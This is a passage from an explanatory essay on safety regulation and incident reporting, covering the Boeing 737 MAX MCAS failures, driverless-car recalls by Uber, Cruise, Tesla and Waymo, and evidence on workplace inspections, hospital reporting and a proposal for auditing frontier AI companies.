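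Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, found a more mixed pattern in 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. The share involving pilot error fell from 42% to 25%, as one would hope with better training and procedures. But the overall mishap rate barely changed, so mishaps without pilot error must have become more common.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based on such counts. A report also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that airlines often missed the chance to learn, especially when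 the cause was a pilot's poor decision, though confidential reporting helped.

There is good evidence that reports lead to particular hazards being removed. It is much harder to say how many crashes this has prevented, because nobody knows which wrong charts would eventually have caused one.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like its predecessors so that airlines would not have to pay for much extra training. It therefore added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, a program that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

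Boeing at first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. During flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. It had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about failures with lower ratings. If Boeing had rated an unintended activation as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

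There was evidence as early as 2012 against the assumption in FAA guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA about it.

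Boeing also did not reconsider its analysis of combined failures after it made MCAS more powerful, and it judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. In 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA had at first planned to do its own review of MCAS but later delegated the final approval to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

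On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, helped the crew find the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Their maintenance report left out important symptoms. Mechanics worked on the aircraft overnight and returned it to service. The next morning a different crew faced the same problem with no third pilot to help, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

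### Nineteen weeks with a known fault

The FAA acted quickly, issuing an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded pilots how to stop a stabiliser that moves on its own. The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA officials had named it in a draft but deleted the reference, and the agency's head later explained that they wanted crews to concentrate on recognising the emergency instead of trying to diagnose MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the symptoms of an MCAS failure were quite different from those pilots had learned to associate with the procedure.

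Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many of them had asked. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots on 27 November, a Boeing official said that a software fix might take about six weeks. When the pilots complained that MCAS depended on one sensor, officials replied that a trained pilot was also part of the system. The pilots answered that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed.

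On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the calculation assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

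The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure translated this forecast into one fatal crash every two years. That exaggerates the danger the FAA expected in the short term, because most of the 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. If each flew for 30 years, the forecast means one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying until July would together have had roughly a 3% chance of a crash. An official reasoning this way might well decide to wait for the software.

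But the forecast fitted the evidence badly. The MAX fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft over 17 months of service, so it had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years, and one aircraft had already crashed. For the forecast to be right, either that crash was very bad luck or the directive had to make the aircraft about 50 times safer. One crash is too few to establish a rate, but it was a good reason to doubt that the rate was so low.

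The weakest number was the 1% of crews assumed to be unable to cope with the fault. By the end of November, the FAA could read in the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report that two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed. If one crew in ten failed to cope, the chance of a crash before July would be about one in four.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. In January it proposed that pilots prepare for the revised MCAS only by reading about it. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk. In February an FAA office had drafted a review that found Boeing had broken no rules in developing MCAS. That finding may have been correct, but following the rules was little evidence that the system was safe. The markings at Los Angeles airport had also met their standard, and the airport still changed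 them.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the directive required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. China and the European Union grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA followed on 13 March.

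### Why the FAA waited for a patch

HSToday reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA's response broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. The process itself was therefore part of the problem. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, explained that the December analysis was meant to decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. In it, the FAA treated the fault like most others, as something airlines can safely fly with until the next repair.

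The process also depended on how fast pilots would react. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* lists decade-old guidance and a lack of quantitative data on human behaviour among the weaknesses the inspector general found. Pilots were supposed to be the interlock on a system they had not known about, and the only test of their reaction time was in Boeing's files. The taped-over key on the Therac-25 had relied on users in much the same way.

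Indonesia's independent investigators took a year to complete their report, and neither they nor the NTSB could ground an aircraft. Meanwhile, the agency that had certified the MAX had to judge whether its approval had been a mistake, relying largely on information from the manufacturer. Confidential reporting also helped little. In November 2018, after the first crash, a captain complained to NASA's reporting system that the MAX flight manual was inadequate. Before that crash, pilots could hardly have reported a design assumption that was hidden from them.

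Grounding the fleet would have been expensive, and the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Investigators had not settled the cause, and the directive described a procedure that had worked on 28 October. Still, airlines could have recovered from a grounding that turned out to be unnecessary. The FAA had already concluded that the design needed to change, so it did not need more evidence that the fault existed.

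### The repair and the reform law

The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The new MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues it had to resolve. The agency also required simulator training and, according to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that a board not involved in the original certification reviewed the changes.

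The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot, and they face penalties for hiding safety-critical information. The FAA must approve the company engineers who check designs on its behalf. The law also required the agency to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots react and to make manufacturers adopt formal safety management like that already used by airlines.

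These changes address the failures of certification more directly than they address the decision to keep flying. A regulator with better information should approve fewer dangerous designs. But the law did not require the FAA to ground an aircraft when the agency's own forecast of deaths exceeds a set number, and it did not give that decision to anyone else. The FAA also still delegates some certification work to manufacturers. It took away Boeing's authority to issue safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and restored part of it in September 2025.

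Aviation's reporting programmes have since had a serious failure. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting works only if people believe it will bring a meaningful response. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in just over three years. These near misses were on record before the collision, but the FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport only afterwards.

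## What happened when cars became software that can be updated?

American car regulation is closer to ship-and-fix than aircraft regulation is. A carmaker needs no federal approval to sell a new model, and it can now repair millions of cars overnight by sending them new software. Updates have made recalls much faster, but regulators have doubted whether some updates from Tesla and Waymo removed the danger.

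### Makers certify their own cars

Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but does not approve models before they go on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives.

Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is a recent example. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla told the agency that it had certified the cars itself, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for the certification the same day. The agency is asking, among other things, how far the certification relied on Tesla's own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. An aircraft maker would have to settle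 such questions with the FAA before its aircraft could carry passengers.

NHTSA's main powers apply after a defect appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. The agency can also investigate and order a recall. If the defect is in software, the repair may be an over-the-air update, sent to the car through an internet connection. This is still legally a recall, so the manufacturer must publicly describe the defect and the remedy. Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, an old problem that over-the-air recalls solve.

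### What companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It covers driverless systems and "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. At first, companies had to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA said in a 2026 statement that common patterns in the reports may point to a defect.

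In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, a change that Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a significant easing of some duties. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and a minimum damage threshold excludes many scrapes. The threshold makes sense, because Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged 78% of 736 crashes reported under the earlier rules to be too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police.

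NHTSA's crash-reporting order was due to expire in April 2026. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to replace it with a permanent rule. But in May 2026 the agency was still asking for approval to reinstate the order's data collection for three years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The main federal record of driverless crashes therefore depended on an order that the agency had to keep renewing.

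That record has two large gaps. Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method does not need mileage, but it cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash less often.

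The other gap is near misses. A driverless car that passes a school bus while children are crossing, but hits nobody, has not crashed. NHTSA often hears about such events from outsiders. For example, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in September 2026 someone asked the agency to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting such events before similar ones end in a crash.

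### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, which investigates selected road crashes as well as air crashes, published its findings in November 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. A car braking hard from that speed needs roughly 30 metres to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

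The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before it could respond, so that false alarms would not cause needless hard braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow the car gently and sound an alarm for the operator. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

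Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was in control. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. AECL had similarly given up independent safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied on software and an operator. Uber had even removed a second person from its test cars a few months before the crash.

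The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as one contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager, no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber did much more than patch the software. It removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car and set up a safety management system. It's hard to say how well this worked, because Uber drove far less afterwards and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require a safety assessment from any company testing self-driving cars on public roads. NHTSA left these assessments voluntary but began requiring crash reports in 2021.

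### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran cars with nobody inside to take over. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, but it is dangerous if the car has lost track of a person it has just hit.

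Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay where they were after such a crash. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Even at the higher of those rates, the fleet had a 61% chance of driving that far without such a crash, so a clean record up to October would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe.

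The company did more damage to itself after the crash. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning and tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but connection problems interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to mislead regulators. In a later settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

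California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Over the following 13 months, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million, because the company could no longer run its service in its most important city.

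### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had been investigating for more than two years. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In many of the frontal collisions, an attentive driver would have had time to brake or steer away.

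Tesla's update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, and it suspended drivers from Autosteer, the steering feature, if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update changed many cars more quickly than garages could have.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query to check whether the recall had fixed the defect. Tesla cars had kept crashing with Autopilot on after receiving the update, and the agency identified 20 such crashes in a letter the next month. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes don't prove that the update failed, since it may have prevented others, and nobody can tell without comparing crashes per mile before and after it. But NHTSA had good reason to object to a safeguard that inattentive drivers could switch off.

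The speed of Tesla's update could not make up for a weakness in the fix, which still relied on drivers to take over from a system that had encouraged them to relax. Boeing relied on pilots in a similar way, and Uber on its operator in Tempe.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, shows how far a driverless service can grow by expanding in stages. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, although no federal regulator has to approve it.

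Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and people drove about 222 billion. Because Waymo must report bumps that most people would ignore, the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

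| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

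A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are far less certain because so few crashes involved them. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could have been anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times as high.

None of Waymo's crashes in the study was fatal, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had roughly a one in three chance of avoiding any. The injury figures also somewhat overstate Waymo's safety. Nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that rate without driving as well as a careful person.

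Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The figures imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about three serious ones instead of 58. The 95% confidence intervals, which account only for chance, are roughly 79% to 85% for the first reduction and 85% to 99% for the second.

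Waymo chose the method for this comparison and raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. It also publishes the data, so others can check the results. Comparisons using several methods favor Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

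This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale". But a crash rate averages many versions of the software over many situations. A new version can be dangerous in one uncommon situation without changing the average enough for anyone to notice.

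### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had long had a feature that moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no trouble at school buses until a version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus might then calculate that it was blocking the bus and start moving to clear the way. As with many of the medical device recalls of the 1990s, a change to software already in use introduced the fault.

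| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new version |
| 22 September | First known case |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send a repair outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the repair in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

The repair was fairly quick. Waymo noticed the first case through its own monitoring, and every car had the new software eight weeks later. Waymo owned all the cars, so it did not have to persuade anyone to install an update. It filed the recall more than three weeks after the repair.

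The gradual release had not caught the fault, however. A car meets far fewer school buses than traffic lights, so a small group of cars may drive for weeks without meeting one in the circumstances that trigger the fault. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from that period, so a safety test based only on crashes would not have revealed the fault.

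Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still in the road. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. The district's letter, quoted by Government Technology, complained that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended". On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

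Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo did not suspend service near schools. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. The comparison is relevant because some passengers would have gone by human-driven car if Waymo had paused, and human drivers illegally pass school buses too. But it is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost Waymo some fares, and it could have resumed service as soon as it had shown that the repair worked.

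### After the update

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair was complete, a Waymo car with no one inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

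The cause differed from the one Waymo had described in its recall, because this time a human assistant gave the wrong answer. The hazard was still a car moving past a bus while children could be crossing. AECL's repair after the Hamilton accident had also dealt with one suspected cause and left other causes of the same danger unfixed. A rule that kept the car waiting until the bus had clearly retracted its stop arm, whatever the assistant answered, might have prevented this violation. It would also leave some cars stuck in traffic when their sensors misread a parked bus.

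Austin reported another violation two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

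According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March. Later changes may have worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police do not see every violation. Counts of how often the cars met a stopped school bus and how often they waited properly would be much better evidence.

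The NTSB is also investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will have changed its software many times. An independent investigation can still find out why Waymo's tests missed the fault, which is more useful for dealing with the next fault than the details of an old version.

Waymo has since found other situations that its cars handle badly. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). At the end of November it announced two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay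 stopped when police signalled by hand.

The June and November faults may have separate causes, but in both cases cars drove into closed roads. Waymo's 82% figure offers little reassurance about freeways because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo started driving on freeways after building a strong record elsewhere, and part of that record does not apply there.

A company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that doesn't, so the number of recalls alone does not show that Waymo is getting more dangerous. But the fleet grew by almost half between the school bus recall and the November recalls. If each car is as likely as before to meet an unforeseen situation, Waymo has to find and repair each fault in about a third less time to keep the expected harm from that fault the same.

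### Permission before driving

Some governments require companies to get permission before they run driverless cars. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public, and a robotaxi company needs further permission to carry passengers. These permits did not prevent the Cruise crash. In August 2023, the state had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service, even though San Francisco's fire department had complained that cars were getting in the way of its crews.

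The permits were more useful after the crash, when California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in 22 days. It could do so because it judged the cars an unreasonable risk and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. NHTSA had to investigate for more than two years to get the Autopilot recall. Texas, where most of the recorded school bus violations took place, required no state permit for driverless cars in 2025. It passed a law that year to introduce one, but the permit relies heavily on the company's own statements about its cars.

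Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on the road. The safety principles guiding that decision must aim for vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, as Cruise did. It also provides for inspectors who, like aviation's investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. The government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

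In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Under rules adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle, and checks the manufacturer's evidence with its own tests. The rules originally limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, which limited how many people a hidden fault could affect.

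Neither system has a record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles, so nobody can yet say whether approval in advance leads to fewer crashes. Requiring approval does harm when it delays cars that are safer than human drivers. Waymo's figures imply that there would have been about 841 more injury crashes if regulators had kept its cars off the road and people had driven those miles.

Approval of the first version also offers limited protection if the software changes every few weeks. European manufacturers therefore need an approved process for managing updates, and they must return to the authority when an update affects something it has approved. Waymo's August 2025 release would have been hard to assess under such a rule. It changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and a reviewer would have needed to test it around school buses to discover that it also changed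 the software's decisions about when to pass them.

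## Which institutional changes have measured effects on accidents?

When an industry becomes safer, it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because several usually happen at once, as they did in aviation. A few researchers have tried to measure the effect of one institution at a time, mostly outside software. The strongest evidence is for workplace inspections, which cut injuries by about a tenth. The evidence is weaker for incident reporting, safety cases and legal liability, partly because the studies often measure something other than what people cite them for.

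### Inspections chosen at random

Simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are misleading. Inspectors often come because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous already. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection. Inspectors may make a firm keep fuller records, so its recorded injuries can rise even as the work gets safer. After the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

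Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a better comparison possible. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's reasons for filing a claim.

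Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% a year and their cost by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over those years. That figure assumes that all injury costs fell by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $83,000.

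The claim of no detectable job loss is well supported, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The interval for sales was much wider, from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study can't exclude a serious loss of business.

A Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence only "moderate", although Levine had compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers did not have Cal/OSHA's list of eligible firms, so they chose the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The rating is fair, but the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them unlikely.

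The study covered small, single-site firms and one regulator. It did not measure whether the threat of an inspection made other firms more careful, so the programme's full effect may have been larger.

The result is harder to apply to software. Cal/OSHA's inspectors had detailed rules to enforce, and injuries were common enough for researchers to measure a reduction. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 1,700 injuries in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% reduction. Nobody could run such a study on failures as rare as the six Therac-25 overdoses.

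In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something like inspections for AI companies. Independent experts would use confidential information about a company's models, training, security and decision-making to check its safety claims. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. An inspection whose effect lasts five years at a factory may therefore have a much shorter effect at a company that releases new software every week.

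### What hospital reporting systems miss

Inspectors look for hazards themselves, while a reporting system depends on other people to notice harm and write it down. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), auditors at the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General tested how well this worked in hospitals. Nurses and doctors reviewed the medical records of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They found 302 cases of harm. The auditors then asked the hospitals which of these their staff had reported, and received answers about 293.

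All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the cases (14%), including two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Four of the unreported deaths were from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

Hospital managers said that in 62% of all cases staff probably did not think there was anything to report, because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened all the time. This was their main explanation, rather than fear of blame, which is the problem that aviation's confidential system addresses. Staff reported every fall but only one of 17 cases of harm from catheters. Managers at 34 hospitals told the auditors that they wanted to hear about any harm, but none of these hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

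The 14% may be somewhat low, because the auditors asked hospitals roughly two years after the events and some may have lost the reports. Some of the harm was also unavoidable. But reporting led to a policy change in only five of the 293 cases.

The auditors repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main findings, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* has more figures.

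| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of harm traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The second study also counted cases found by other means, such as medical record reviews and real-time patient monitoring, so hospitals may not have gotten better at reporting. Over the same decade, the share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital fell only from 27% to 25%, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. This gives no sign that reporting had a large benefit, though nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

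Making reports compulsory helps less than one might expect, because many required reports are never filed. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases in the later study to the authorities, but they reported only five. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018) estimated that employers failed to report at least half of severe workplace injuries to OSHA.

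### Reports without investigations

Even complete reporting would not prevent many accidents by itself. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that hospitals "collect too much and do too little" because they copied aviation's reporting system without the investigations that made it effective. Airlines had investigated serious accidents for decades before they began collecting reports of smaller problems, so they already had people to follow up on those reports. A mechanic who found one defective wire could prompt checks on every aircraft of that type. Healthcare built databases of reports but had no such investigators to act on them.

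About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in Britain's national health reporting system were falls. Hospitals learn almost nothing from each additional report of an ordinary fall, and a hospital that keeps reporting the same accident has learned little from its earlier reports. Macrae proposes asking staff to report particular kinds of serious or surprising events, and giving the reports to a safety team independent of the managers whose work they concern. Managers would then have to account for the improvements they had made instead of the number of incidents.

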